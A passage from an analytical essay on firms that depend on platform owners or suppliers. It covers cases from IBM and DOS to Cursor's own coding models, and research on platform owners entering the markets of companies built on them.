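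Commits and changed lines would be an especially poor measure of how much attention Bun's engineers give to other companies' problems. A Claude Code bot was already Bun's most prolific contributor by some measures before the sale, and the later rewrite in Rust replaced a huge amount of code.

Issue counts are also ambiguous. Redis received fewer new issues after its licence change, which could mean the software had matured or its users had left. If coding agents file more reports, the number of open issues could rise even if maintainers fix bugs as quickly as before.

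The share of accepted changes that come from outside the owner is more informative, because it shows whether anybody else knows the code well enough to take over. Among regular contributions to Redis, the outside share fell from about two thirds of commits to zero. A company such as Factory could also track whether serious bugs in Bun take longer to fix when they don't affect Claude Code. If that gap widened over several releases, Factory would have good reason to prepare a fork or test its agent on Node.js.

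The comparison has no clear starting date for uv because it is uncertain whether OpenAI's purchase of Astral has closed. Changes in the repository since the announcement may reflect only how Astral's engineers work while they wait for a new owner.

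## Operating-system and platform owners that depended on suppliers

Users of Bun or uv can keep using the code they have. Earlier platform owners usually couldn't do the same because they depended on proprietary products, but enough time has passed to see how their decisions turned out. The useful facts in each case are what the company depended on, what its agreement didn't settle, what caused the break, how the company responded and what the response cost.

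### IBM and Microsoft

In 1980 IBM wanted to start selling a personal computer within about a year, so it bought most of the parts from other companies. It also needed an operating system, and the obvious candidate was CP/M, from Gary Kildall's company Digital Research. According to ITPro's *Six key events that helped Microsoft dominate the PC platform*, IBM wanted to pay a flat fee instead of royalties and to drop the CP/M name, and it insisted on a strict non-disclosure agreement. The talks failed, and IBM turned to Microsoft, which was already supplying the machine's BASIC programming language.

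Microsoft had no operating system to sell IBM. *The IBM PC Part 3* (2012) recounts that Microsoft relied on Seattle Computer Products, a small company where Tim Paterson was still turning a "quick and dirty" system into a saleable one. Bill Gates reckoned that Microsoft was three months behind schedule on the day it finalised the contract with IBM.

Microsoft first licensed Paterson's system non-exclusively. On July 27, 1981, about two weeks before IBM announced the PC, it paid another $50,000 for exclusive rights, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft bought MS-DOS on July 27, 1981*. Tom's Hardware's *The Start of an Empire* (2011) puts the price at $75,000, which presumably includes the earlier licence.

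IBM's own licence remained non-exclusive, so Microsoft could sell the system, DOS, to anyone. Accounts of the price differ. ITPro mentions royalties, while Tom's Hardware reports that IBM paid $400,000 for DOS and BASIC together. If IBM did pay a lump sum of $400,000, it got a bargain. At a royalty of $10 a copy, it would have paid that much by its 40,000th computer, and it went on to sell millions. Hold-up theory mostly concerns suppliers that later raise their prices. A lump sum would have protected IBM against that for the version it bought, but not against Microsoft selling DOS to other companies.

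This didn't matter until other companies could build compatible computers. IBM had used widely available parts and published the PC's technical details, so the main obstacle was the BIOS, a small built-in program that starts the computer and handles its basic functions. Compaq wrote its own version and announced a compatible machine in late 1982. Other manufacturers followed, and Microsoft sold them an operating system almost identical to IBM's.

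New IBM-compatible computers gave programmers more reason to write for DOS, and the resulting programs gave customers more reason to buy any machine that ran DOS. Customers could now replace IBM's computer with a cheaper one, but they still needed Microsoft's software. Control of the PC standard had passed from IBM to Microsoft, one of its suppliers.

IBM also offered a version of CP/M for the PC from a second supplier, but it cost about $240, compared with $40 for DOS, and few customers bought it. Once most programs required DOS, this alternative gave IBM almost no bargaining power with Microsoft.

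IBM's main attempt to escape its dependence on Microsoft was a 1985 agreement to develop a new operating system, OS/2, jointly with Microsoft. After Microsoft's own Windows became a hit in 1990, the partnership broke up and IBM continued OS/2 alone. By 1995 IBM was competing with Microsoft in operating systems and office software but still needed Windows for its computers. A federal judge later found that Microsoft had withheld IBM's licence for Windows 95 until fifteen minutes before the official launch. IBM sold its PC business to Lenovo in 2005.

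An exclusive licence might not have protected IBM. Microsoft could have refused to grant one, and another company could have written a compatible operating system, as Digital Research later did. IBM was also defending a government antitrust case at the time, which may have made it wary of owning every part of the PC. Still, Microsoft got the exclusivity that IBM lacked by paying Seattle Computer Products only $50,000, a low price because hardly anyone knew yet what the rights would be worth.

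### Apple's developer tools and Microsoft Office

In 1994 Apple began moving the Mac from Motorola's 68000 processors to PowerPC chips, which Motorola and IBM made. Programmers needed a new compiler, the tool that turns their code into instructions for a particular processor. Apple had its own tools, but many programmers preferred CodeWarrior, which Metrowerks, a small Canadian company, had released in December 1993. CodeWarrior could produce programs for both kinds of Mac.

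Metrowerks sold CodeWarrior directly to programmers, so its commitment to the Mac depended on that business staying worthwhile. In August 1999 Motorola, one of Apple's processor suppliers, bought Metrowerks and with it CodeWarrior, the most important tool for writing Mac software.

Apple already had the beginnings of a replacement in Project Builder, a development tool it acquired when it bought NeXT in 1997. It had bought NeXT mainly for the operating system that became Mac OS X. Apple rewrote Project Builder, then released a free successor, Xcode, in 2003.

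The value of Xcode became clear in 2005, when Apple announced that Macs would move again, from PowerPC to Intel chips. By then Metrowerks belonged to Freescale, Motorola's former chip business, which still made PowerPC processors. If Apple had still depended on CodeWarrior, it would have needed Freescale to help Mac programmers abandon Freescale's own chips. With Xcode, Apple could supply the new compiler itself.

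Programmers had to do much of the work of switching. Many had built their applications on PowerPlant, a Metrowerks library of ready-made windows, menus and other components. Freescale dropped its Mac tools, so these programmers had to move their projects to Xcode and often rewrite parts of them. When a platform owner stops depending on a supplier, it can therefore create similar work for everyone who builds on the platform.

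Apple had less control over Microsoft Office, which many businesses considered essential. In 1997, when Apple was losing money, Microsoft wanted it to favour Internet Explorer over Netscape's browser. Evidence in the later antitrust case against Microsoft included a manager's advice to Bill Gates that threatening to cancel the next Mac version of Office was Microsoft's strongest bargaining point.

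Under an August 1997 agreement with Apple, Microsoft promised to keep releasing Office for the Mac for five years and bought $150 million of non-voting Apple shares. Apple made Internet Explorer the Mac's default browser, and the companies settled their patent disputes. Apple made concessions under pressure, but it got five years in which customers could buy a Mac without worrying that Microsoft would drop Office.

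Microsoft's promise to keep releasing Office gave little protection against the loss of features. After the promise expired, Microsoft released a 2008 version that could not run macros, the small programs many companies used to automate their spreadsheets. It restored macros in the next version. The promise probably would not have prevented this even if it had still been in force. A toolmaker that secures access to a lab's models for five years has a similar problem, because the agreement may not set a minimum standard for the quality of those models.

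Apple used the time to reduce its dependence on Microsoft. It introduced its own browser, Safari, in 2003 and its own office programs over the next few years. Those programs didn't replace Office for most businesses, but Microsoft kept producing Office for the Mac after 2002, presumably because it was profitable.

### Apple's maps and processors

Apple wrote the map application on the first iPhone, released in 2007, and Google supplied the map data. Two years later Google gave Android phones free spoken directions, which the iPhone's application lacked. The press reported that Apple wanted the feature and that Google asked in return for more prominent branding or a place for its location-sharing service. The original arrangement evidently didn't entitle Apple to features that Google developed later.

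Apple started buying small mapping companies in 2009. In September 2012 it replaced Google's maps with its own in the new version of the iPhone's software, reportedly with about a year left on its contract with Google. The new maps misplaced towns, distorted bridges and lacked public-transport directions. Nine days after the release, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, apologised and suggested that customers try competing products, including Google's. The head of iPhone software lost his job, and Google released its own maps application for the iPhone in December.

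Maps are harder to replace than compilers. Engineers can test a compiler against written rules before releasing it, much as OpenAI could with Pando. A map consists of separate facts about the world, which can be wrong even when the software is correct. A map that lists 50 million places and gets 99% of them right still has 500,000 errors, which users will find before the company does. Google had spent years collecting corrections, some from people using iPhones. Apple could not easily get the same help until it released its own maps.

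Even so, Apple could have first offered its new maps alongside Google's. Because it replaced Google's all at once, the problems with its data became a public embarrassment. Apple later began rebuilding its maps with data from its own survey vehicles, and finished those for the United States in January 2020.

Apple replaced its processor supplier much more slowly. In April 2008 it bought P.A. Semi, a company of about 150 people, for a reported $278 million. P.A. Semi designed PowerPC chips, which Apple had just stopped using, so Apple bought the company mainly to hire its chip designers. Apple put the first chip under its own name in the iPad in 2010 and its first fully custom processor core in the iPhone in 2012.

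Macs continued to use Intel's processors throughout this period. The main weakness of this arrangement was its reliance on Intel's schedule for improved manufacturing, which Intel repeatedly missed. A supply contract can fix prices and quantities, but it can't guarantee that a chip supplier will solve an engineering problem on time. Apple announced on June 22, 2020 that it would switch Macs to its own chips within two years, and the first of the new Macs arrived that November.

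Apple had tested its own chip designs in phones and tablets for a decade before it began replacing Intel's chips in Macs. It switched one model at a time, and a translation program let customers keep using software written for Intel chips. Programmers could often rebuild their applications for both kinds of Mac in Xcode, which Apple had built to end an earlier dependency, and this made it easier for Apple to leave Intel. Apple stopped selling its last Intel Mac in June 2023, about a year later than planned.

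Apple still depends on suppliers for its Mac processors. Intel used to design and make them. Apple now controls the design, but it licenses the basic instruction set from Arm, a British company, and relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the chips.

### Linux and BitKeeper

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, began using BitKeeper in February 2002 to manage changes to the kernel, the core of the operating system. BitKeeper was proprietary, but Larry McVoy's company, BitMover, let open-source projects use it for free. Webster (2005), in *KernelTrap No More Free BitKeeper*, repeats a claim that the pace of kernel development doubled in the three years after Torvalds adopted it.

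The free licence had unusual conditions. *BitKeeper goes open source* (Willis, 2016) explains that users could not contribute to any other version-control program and that BitKeeper sent records of their changes to BitMover's servers. The people who best understood the dependency had therefore agreed not to build an alternative. Some developers refused to use BitKeeper for this reason, but Torvalds thought the open-source programs were nowhere near good enough.

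The licence could not bind people who had never accepted it. In late February 2005 Andrew Tridgell, another prominent open-source programmer, wrote a tool that could exchange data with BitKeeper. He said he had never used BitKeeper and so was never subject to its terms. McVoy told Barr in *BitKeeper and Linux* that he regarded the work as copying. He also feared that a faulty tool could corrupt some of the more than 10,000 copies of the Linux database. An earlier case of corruption had cost $35,000 to repair.

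Talks failed, and BitMover gave the kernel developers three months to move. It offered a more limited open-source client as a replacement and invited anyone who wanted more to switch to the commercial version.

In *Linus on the BK withdrawal* (2005), Torvalds asked readers not to blame BitMover and said that he had decided himself to stop using BitKeeper. McVoy said that Torvalds had encouraged him to end the free version because it cost BitMover more than it brought in. Both accounts differ from the way people often tell the story, as a supplier abruptly cutting off its customer.

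Supporting users of the free version cost BitMover about $500,000 a year, so cutting them off would save money even if none of them bought the commercial version. The test for when cutting off a customer is profitable therefore favored doing so, but it ignores the possibility that the customer will write a replacement and give it to everyone else.

Torvalds made the first commit to Git on April 7, the day after his message. He said in GitHub's *Git turns 20* (2025) that he needed about ten days before he could use it for the kernel, and roughly another week before his first merge. He also said he had been thinking about the design for four months. That timeline is hard to reconcile with Tridgell's date for the tool, or with Torvalds's own description at the time of a conflict lasting "the last month or two". Either way, he already knew what he wanted because he had used BitKeeper for three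 years.

He also kept the first version small. It had to serve a group of expert programmers who already understood BitKeeper's main ideas, run fast on a very large project, and detect corrupted data, but it didn't have to be pleasant to use. At first he typed its low-level commands by hand. He avoided BitKeeper's methods so that McVoy could not accuse him of copying them. By August he had handed the project to Junio Hamano, who still maintained it twenty years later.

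The withdrawal temporarily slowed Linux development and took a few months of its leader's attention, but it did far more damage to BitMover. It prompted another programmer, Matt Mackall, to write a second competitor, Mercurial, and Git eventually took most of the market. BitMover released BitKeeper as open source in May 2016, when it had about two years of money left, and McVoy said that competing with Git and GitHub had proved too hard.

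### Google and Java

Google bought a start-up called Android in 2005 to create software for mobile phones. It needed programmers to write applications, and about six million of them already knew Java, a language invented by Sun Microsystems. Google negotiated with Sun for a licence to the whole Java platform, according to Breyer's (2021) opinion for the Supreme Court in *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc*. Sun wanted Java programs to run on any machine that supported Java, but Google didn't want to impose that requirement, and the talks broke down.

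Andy Rubin, who led Android, wrote in an email quoted by eWeek that if Sun would not cooperate, Google could either use Microsoft's C# language and related software or "do Java anyway" and defend the decision. The first option would have made Google dependent on a larger competitor, and Google chose the second.

About 100 Google engineers spent more than three years building the Android platform. They wrote nearly all of the code themselves, but copied part of Java's interface, about 11,500 lines of Sun's declaring code for 37 groups of functions, so that programmers could keep using commands they knew. Declaring code connects a command to the code that carries it out. For example, it connects "java.lang.Math.max(4, 6)" to the code that finds the larger of the two numbers, which Google wrote itself.

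Google could replace Sun's software, but switching away from Java would have been hard because six million people had already learned it. Google copied just enough of Java to avoid having to retrain them.

Google had no licence for the Java code it copied for Android. Sun never sued, and its chief executive publicly congratulated Google when it announced the platform. But Sun's goodwill gave Google no contractual protection when Oracle bought Sun in 2010, acquired its copyrights and sued the same year. eWeek's *Oracle Focuses on Internal Google Emails in Copyright Case* reports that Oracle's lawyers used internal emails at trial to argue that Google had known it needed a licence.

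Google v. Oracle lasted more than ten years. A trial judge ruled that copyright didn't protect the copied material, but an appeals court reversed him. A second jury found that the copying was fair use, which US copyright law permits without a licence, and the appeals court reversed that too. Haynes Boone's *Copyright Case of the Century Decided* puts the dispute at $9 billion, and McDermott's *SCOTUS Says 'Fair Use' in Google v. Oracle Copyright Battle* says Oracle was expected to seek more than $10 billion. At the lower figure, a 1% chance of losing amounted to an expected loss of $90 million, before legal fees.

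In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of Java's declaring code was fair use. The Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright protected the code. An AI lab that accepts requests in a competitor's API format could cite this decision, but the law firm Haynes Boone considers the law still unclear.

Google reduced its exposure before it won Oracle's lawsuit over Android's use of Java. In 2016 it moved Android to an open-source version of Java, and a year later it officially supported Kotlin, a newer language from JetBrains that works with existing Java code. Google could have adopted open-source Java much earlier, although the licence had conditions that phone makers might not have liked. Its gamble on not doing so still paid off commercially, as Android had produced more than $42 billion in revenue by 2015, while the lawsuit continued.

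### Microsoft and GitHub

Microsoft depended on GitHub and bought it before that dependence caused problems. It already kept many of its open-source projects there when it closed its own code host, CodePlex, in 2017. GitHub also let Microsoft reach programmers who didn't use Windows. But GitHub was an independent company that a competitor could buy, and Google was reportedly interested.

In June 2018, Microsoft announced that it would buy GitHub for $7.5 billion in stock (Microsoft, 2018). GitHub then had more than 28 million developers. Many distrusted the new owner, and some moved their projects to competing hosts. Microsoft promised that GitHub would "operate independently" and that developers could still use any programming language, tool, operating system or cloud. When the deal closed, GitHub's new chief executive, Nat Friedman, repeated both commitments in *Pull request successfully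 merged. Starting build…*.

The promise of independence held for almost seven years. In August 2025 Thomas Dohmke, Friedman's successor, announced that he would leave, and Microsoft moved GitHub into CoreAI, its group for AI platforms and tools, as CRN's *Microsoft Moves GitHub Into CoreAI Group, CEO Confirms Upcoming Departure* (2025) reports. Microsoft didn't plan to replace him as chief executive, according to an Axios report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to integrate GitHub more closely with its CoreAI unit* (2025). TechRadar's *GitHub CEO resigns* (2025) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calling internal organisational boundaries "meaningless". GitHub remains a separate product, but it is hard to describe it as operating independently.

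The promise of free choice seems to have held up better. GitHub still hosts projects from Microsoft's competitors, and Copilot offers Anthropic's models. Customers can check this promise because they would notice if GitHub stopped them from deploying software to Amazon's cloud, but they can't see whether GitHub's managers are free to refuse a request from Microsoft. OpenAI's vague promise about Astral's tools is also hard to check, unlike Anthropic's promise about Bun's licence.

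By October 2026, GitHub was about 60% of the way through its move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026). That June, Microsoft had turned to Amazon for extra capacity for GitHub (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*). Microsoft's ownership may have made GitHub's service worse, since the migration adds risk while traffic from coding agents is already straining the service. *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists eight incidents in October.

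Users mostly stayed. GitHub claimed to have over 150 million developers by August 2025, more than five times the number at the time of the deal. Users may have stayed partly because some records are hard to move along with the code. Torvalds said in 2025 that every hosting site has its own way of tracking bugs, partly to keep people there, and that he would prefer a common system.

In October 2026 Entire, a start-up run by former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke, launched an alternative to GitHub built around AI agents (Kelly, 2026, *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke's startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative*). Microsoft now has a competitor with inside knowledge of GitHub. Still, because Microsoft had bought GitHub in 2018, it already owned the place where most programmers kept their public work when it wanted to sell an AI coding assistant three years later. It could hardly have secured that advantage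 through a contract in 2018.

### Which responses worked

| Company and dependency | What the terms left open | Trigger | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM: DOS | Sales to other computer makers | Compatible PCs | OS/2, at first with Microsoft | Control of the PC standard |
| Apple: CodeWarrior | Support for future Macs | Motorola's purchase; new Mac system | Xcode | Programmers' time |
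| Apple: Office | Features; supply after 2002 | Threat to cancel | Five-year agreement | Default browser; patent claims |
| Apple: Google's maps | New features | Spoken directions on Android | Own maps | Poor release and years of repair |
| Apple: Intel's chips | Arrival of better chips | Intel's delays | Own designs | Twelve years of preparation |
| Linux: BitKeeper | Tools by people outside the licence | Tridgell's tool | Git | Months of disruption |
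| Google: Java | Everything, without a licence | Oracle's purchase of Sun | Court case; open-source Java | A decade of legal risk |
| Microsoft: GitHub | A sale to a rival | None | Purchase | $7.5 billion |

Apple's most successful replacements ran alongside the old products for years. Apple developed Xcode while programmers could still use CodeWarrior, and it tested its own chips in phones while Intel supplied the Mac. A company that does this pays for two solutions at once, but it can choose when to switch. Apple also started work on maps three years before it needed them, but it gave up most of that advantage by removing Google's maps on a single day.

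Git worked without any overlap, but its circumstances were unusual. Its main user was also its designer, the first users were experts, and everyone could fall back on exchanging patches, small files that describe edits. A company with thousands of ordinary customers can't assume that those customers will put up with raw commands for a few months.

Apple also tended to buy a possible replacement for its supplier instead of the supplier. It got the ancestor of Xcode by buying NeXT and chip designers by buying P.A. Semi. These purchases were far cheaper than buying Intel, and they didn't alert the supplier to an immediate threat. OpenAI's purchase of Pierre looks similar if OpenAI wants to depend less on GitHub. But Apple also bought mapping companies, and its maps release was still bad.

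IBM's experience shows the danger of responding too late. In 1981 it could probably have bought the original system outright for less than it reportedly paid Microsoft. Six years later it could not regain control with its own operating system, because customers had already invested in DOS programs. Apple's 1997 Office agreement with Microsoft worked better, perhaps because Microsoft made money from Mac users and had reasons to keep Apple in business while antitrust officials were watching.

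These cases are a biased sample, because writers are more likely to describe dramatic breaks than uneventful relationships. Suppose 1,000 companies each depend on a critical supplier and 50 of these relationships end badly. If historians describe 40 of those failures and only 10 of the other 950 relationships, 80% of the recorded cases are failures, although the true rate is 5%. Apple has used Arm's technology since the 1990s without a famous crisis, and Dell has sold computers with Microsoft's operating systems for even longer.

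These cases probably also make building a replacement look easier than it is. Half of them come from Apple, which by 2012 had far more money than most companies ever will. Even Apple failed to build a new operating system in the 1990s. It spent years on Copland, cancelled it in 1996 and bought NeXT instead. Smaller companies that lose a supplier and can't replace it often disappear before anyone records what happened to them.

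## Platform owners that compete with companies built on them

Most of the companies in those histories owned a platform and worried about a supplier. A company that builds on someone else's platform has to worry that the owner will start selling the same product. App developers call this "Sherlocking". *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) traces the word to Apple copying Watson, an independent search program, into its own program, Sherlock.

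### Why an owner enters or holds back

A platform owner usually already earns something from a successful complement, through a fee or extra sales of the platform. If it enters the market itself, it can keep the complement's profit too. It could raise the fee instead, but entry lets it pick out the best products, which is hard to do with fees. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, point out that Amazon sets fees for outside sellers by product category, so an increase would affect weak products along with strong ones.

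When a platform owner starts competing with the companies built on its platform, it discourages others from building there. Suppose an AI lab earns $2 million a year from each of 200 toolmakers that use its model, and could earn another $30 million a year by selling one popular kind of tool itself. The lab would come out $10 million ahead if 10 toolmakers responded by moving to another lab's model, but $10 million behind if 20 did. Even toolmakers that don't compete with the new tool may leave because they suspect the lab will enter their market next.

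A platform owner would like to promise not to compete with outside companies before they invest, but once a company has built a popular product that is hard to move to another platform, the owner can profit by breaking that promise. This resembles the hold-up problem, except that the owner takes the company's customers instead of demanding better terms.

Intel sold more processors when there were good devices and programs to use with them, and it knew it couldn't make all of these complements itself. *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Gawer and Henderson, 2007) describes how Intel tried to reassure outside companies, which reasonably feared that it would squeeze them later. According to Zhu and Liu's summary of the study, Intel competed only where a complement contained a new interface to the platform, and even then it used its internal structure and procedures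 to signal that it wanted others to make money.

Intel kept the engineers who promoted new interfaces apart from the business units that sold its own complements. The engineers' laboratory had no profit target, and Intel let other companies use interfaces such as USB without paying royalties. The engineers had little reason to pass a partner's plans to Intel's sales staff, because their job was to get interfaces adopted and partners would have stopped talking to them. But Gawer and Cusumano found in an earlier study that Intel sometimes entered a market because it was dissatisfied with outside companies' work and wanted to spur them on.

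### Netscape and Twitter

Netscape's browser made Windows more useful, but Microsoft feared that programmers would start writing for the browser instead of for Windows, which would have let their programs run on any operating system. In the US antitrust case, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found in 1999 that Microsoft had proposed in June 1995 that Netscape leave the Windows 95 browser market to Microsoft. After Netscape refused, Microsoft withheld technical information until October, which kept Netscape's Windows 95 browser out of most of the holiday season.

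Microsoft also gave its own browser away, built it into Windows and barred computer makers from removing it. According to estimates cited in the judge's findings, Netscape's share of browser use fell from 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997. An appeals court agreed in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally protected its operating-system monopoly, but it overturned an order to split the company. By then AOL had owned Netscape for two years. *Friends or foes?*, a survey of research on platform owners that compete with companies on their platforms, observes that antitrust action has rarely helped companies in Netscape's position.

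Microsoft earned nothing directly from its free browser, so its motive was to protect its Windows platform. An AI lab could likewise see a coding tool that offers several labs' models as a threat, because the tool makes each model easier to replace.

Twitter's early users often read and wrote posts through apps made by other companies. In 2010 Twitter bought one of these apps, Tweetie, and made it the official iPhone app. In March 2011 it told developers to stop building apps that reproduced its main service, because it wanted users to have a consistent experience. It also had a business reason, since it was starting to sell ads that outside apps didn't have to show.

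In August 2012 Twitter limited new third-party apps for reading and posting tweets to 100,000 users each unless it gave permission for more. Existing apps that already had more users than that could double their user numbers. A developer could therefore keep a small business but had little reason to spend money improving the app. In January 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter cut off the main surviving apps without warning and then changed its terms to ban apps that substituted for its own.

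### What happens after an owner enters

Famous cases like these could give a misleading picture of how platform owners usually behave. Zhu and Liu studied how often Amazon, which sells goods itself and also lets others sell on its site, started selling the same products as those outside sellers. In June 2013 they gathered data on 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered. By April 2014 Amazon was selling 4,852 of them, or 3%.

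Amazon tended to choose products that sold well and had good reviews. The odds of entry were 25% higher for products rated above four stars than for unrated products. Amazon avoided products that took work to sell. The odds of entry fell by about 10% for each extra answer per month that sellers gave to customers' questions. Zhu and Liu think Amazon differs from Intel because Intel's partners had to spend heavily on products made for its chips and needed some assurance first, while a seller can list a product on Amazon cheaply and be content with a few months' profit.

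To measure the effects, they matched each product Amazon had started selling itself with a similar one it had not. The products Amazon had started selling had sales ranks 57% lower, and a lower rank means more sales. Shipping cost $1.84 less on average, and prices were about the same. Buyers benefited, but affected sellers cut the number of products they offered on Amazon by 24.1% relative to other sellers.

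*Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) examines what developers do before a platform owner releases a competing app. Apple and Google often copy each other, so when Apple releases its own version of a type of iPhone app, developers of similar Android apps can expect Google to follow. Google ended up in the same market in 84% of 31 such cases between 2007 and 2015. For three of these cases (flashlights, podcasts and a feature that locks a phone to one app), Wen and Zhu compared the threatened developers' apps with others in the same categories.

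Threatened developers reduced innovation on the affected apps by 5.1% and raised prices by 1.8%, apparently to earn what they could from them while they still could. They also shifted effort to other apps, releasing 4% more updates to their existing ones and 3% to 10% more new ones. But developers whose threatened apps were popular increased innovation on them by 7.8%. Because many of the apps duplicated one another, Wen and Zhu leave open whether consumers were worse off.

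Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, found a very different result when they studied Google's release of its Photos app in May 2015. They compared 1,266 photography apps with 5,700 entertainment apps on Android for three months before and after the release. The monthly chance that a photography app would receive a major update rose by 9.6 percentage points relative to the entertainment apps, a large effect given that the average across the whole sample was under 2%. The later journal version reports the same figure from 6,620 apps.

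Foerderer and colleagues attribute the increase to attention. The photography apps got more reviews, which brought their developers customers and ideas. When the researchers accounted for the extra reviews, the gap between the two groups after the release shrank from 7.1 to 4.5 percentage points, so by that measure attention explains a little over a third of the difference. The apps' ratings did not fall, so their developers don't seem to have been trying to win back disappointed users.

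Timing probably explains much of the disagreement with Wen and Zhu. They measured how developers responded to the threat of entry, when developers had a competitor to fear but no new users to gain. Google Photos arrived unannounced, and Google had rarely entered its developers' markets before, so developers had no time to cut back before coverage in major newspapers brought them attention. Three months is long enough for developers to finish a feature that is nearly ready, but too short to show whether they were still investing a year later.

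The products also differ in how much room they leave for rivals. People who edit pictures may use several apps, but few need two flashlight apps. When Amazon competes with an outside seller, it offers the same item. Foerderer and colleagues also counted every photography app as affected, including many that overlapped little with Google's. Leyden avoids this by using embeddings of app descriptions to measure how similar each app was to Apple's product.

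Leyden's study covers 23 cases between 2016 and 2021 in which Apple entered an app market, with similar Android apps for comparison. In many of these markets, Apple's entry had no significant effect on several of the outcomes studied. Where it did have an effect, the closest rivals were generally the most affected. The effects also depended on how Apple entered. Rival apps' prices rose by an average of $1.17 when Apple built a feature into the iPhone's operating system, but by $0.15 when it released a separate app. The share of rival apps that were free fell by 16.5 percentage points when Apple built the feature in and by 1.6 points when it released a separate app.

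Platform owners also differ. Jamison, Tecza and Wang found that Apple's new apps benefited outside developers, while Google's reduced the number of people using developers' apps on Android. Halckenhaeusser and colleagues (2025), whom Leyden cites, found that Apple tends to enter categories where users are dissatisfied and innovation is slow, unlike Amazon, which targets successful products. A toolmaker can therefore learn more from a lab's past behaviour, and from how closely the lab's product resembles the toolmaker's own, than from any average effect.

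### Microsoft's extensions

Microsoft's terms barred editors forked from VS Code from using its marketplace, but many of their users ran Microsoft's extensions anyway. In April 2025, Microsoft's C and C++ extension stopped working in Cursor and other forks. According to the Eclipse Foundation, the extension's licence had restricted it to Microsoft's own products since 2020, but Microsoft had only now begun to enforce the clause. Cursor's *[SOLVED] C/C++ Extension* told users that the latest versions of several other closed Microsoft extensions, including those for Python, C# and work on remote machines, had also stopped working.

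Microsoft says it makes its extensions open source whenever possible, but keeps some closed because they contain proprietary code, connect to products it licenses, or come from parts of the company with different business models. These reasons explain the restrictive licences, but not why Microsoft enforced a five-year-old clause in April 2025. That month, it also released an agent mode for Copilot to all VS Code users, competing directly with Cursor's main product. Microsoft had little to gain from enforcement when the forks were small, but by 2025 its free extensions were making a serious competitor's product more useful.

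The Eclipse Foundation criticised Microsoft for using openness to win adoption and then making important parts harder to access once AI became a selling point. The foundation promotes a rival platform for building editors, so it stands to benefit from this criticism, but it accepted that Microsoft was "fully within its rights". Cursor had been relying on Microsoft's extensions with no clear right to use them. In *Compliance*, a thread on Cursor's own forum, a user asked how the company could offer them without breaking the marketplace's terms.

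Cursor issued a quick fix and then built replacement extensions. Cursor's *New In-house Extensions (C++, C#, SSH, DevContainers, WSL, Python)* lists six, all built from open alternatives. The Python one uses basedpyright, itself a fork of an open-source Microsoft tool. The replacements lacked one way of connecting to remote machines, and a Python programmer complained of losing inline hints they had used heavily. Cursor also moved its extension library to Open VSX and, according to Cursor's *Extension Marketplace Changes*, began maintaining its own versions of many popular extensions.

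The restriction used up engineering time at Cursor and annoyed some users, but the company kept growing. By December 2025 Cursor had more than a million daily users and 50,000 business customers, according to Contrary Research, a site run by a venture-capital firm. Microsoft had limited power to hurt Cursor because other people had already written usable substitutes.

### Claude subscriptions in outside agents

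Anthropic also sells monthly subscriptions to Claude, including individual plans that cost up to $200 and come with Claude Code. Some outside agents, notably OpenCode, let subscribers use these plans by sending requests to Anthropic's servers that appeared to come from Claude Code. Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. In April it announced that subscriptions would no longer cover use through OpenClaw and other outside agents. Subscribers could still run Claude in them but had to pay for that use separately.

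Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said in January that Anthropic's terms already prohibited the practice. He added that outside harnesses produced unusual traffic without the usage data that helps Anthropic diagnose faults. This concern is reasonable because users often blame a model for problems that its harness causes. In April, Boris Cherny of the same team gave cost as the main reason, saying that Anthropic hadn't designed its subscriptions for the way people used these tools.

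Outside agents can make a subscription unprofitable. Suppose 100 people each pay $200 a month. Ninety use $100 worth of computing and ten use $800 worth, so the average cost is $170 and the lab makes $30 per subscriber. If agents that run day and night raise the number of heavy users to twenty, the average cost rises to $240 and the lab loses $40 per subscriber. Outside agents may also cost more to serve for the same work if they use cached prompts poorly. Cherny said he had sent code changes to OpenClaw to improve its use of them.

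Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, complained that Anthropic had copied popular features into its own closed program and then locked out open source. He worked for OpenAI by then, but the cost argument does have a weakness, because Anthropic could have applied the same usage limit to every subscriber, whichever agent they chose. Instead it charged extra only for outside agents, which also gave Claude Code a price advantage.

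That advantage may be large. Forbes reported in March 2026 that, by Cursor's internal estimates, a subscriber to a $200 Claude Code plan could use up to $2,000 of computing in 2025 and about $5,000 by early 2026. If Cursor valued the computing at API prices, Anthropic's own cost was probably much lower, but a toolmaker paying those prices would lose money offering the same amount of use for $200. Economists call this a margin squeeze, where the owner charges rivals so much for an input, relative to its own retail price, that they can't make a profit.

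OpenCode removed its support for Claude subscriptions, and OpenAI let its subscribers use their plans in OpenCode. OpenAI was trying to win programmers from Anthropic, so it had more to gain from programmers' goodwill.

### Cursor's own models

The large labs are unlikely to copy Intel's restraint. Intel valued complements mainly because they helped sell processors, but coding agents have become a major source of the labs' revenue, and the labs also learn from them how to improve their models. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI and Google followed with their own agents within months, but Cursor kept growing. The labs' launches may have drawn attention to coding tools in general, as Google Photos did for photo apps, although better models would also have helped every coding tool.

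Cursor also lets users choose among competing labs' best models, a feature that no lab has much reason to copy. But offering that choice depends on the labs' cooperation, as Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf and OpenAI's notice to Cursor showed. Training its own models gives Cursor something to sell if a lab withdraws its models or raises its prices.

Cursor started building its own models with autocomplete, where it could learn from which suggestions programmers accepted or rejected. In September 2025, it said its autocomplete model handled over 400 million requests a day, and that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions but programmers accepted them 28% more often. In October 2025, Cursor released its first coding-agent model, Composer, which it described as four times as fast as similarly capable models.

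Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6. Having its own cheap model gives Cursor more bargaining power with the labs, though it still needs their models for customers who want the strongest ones.

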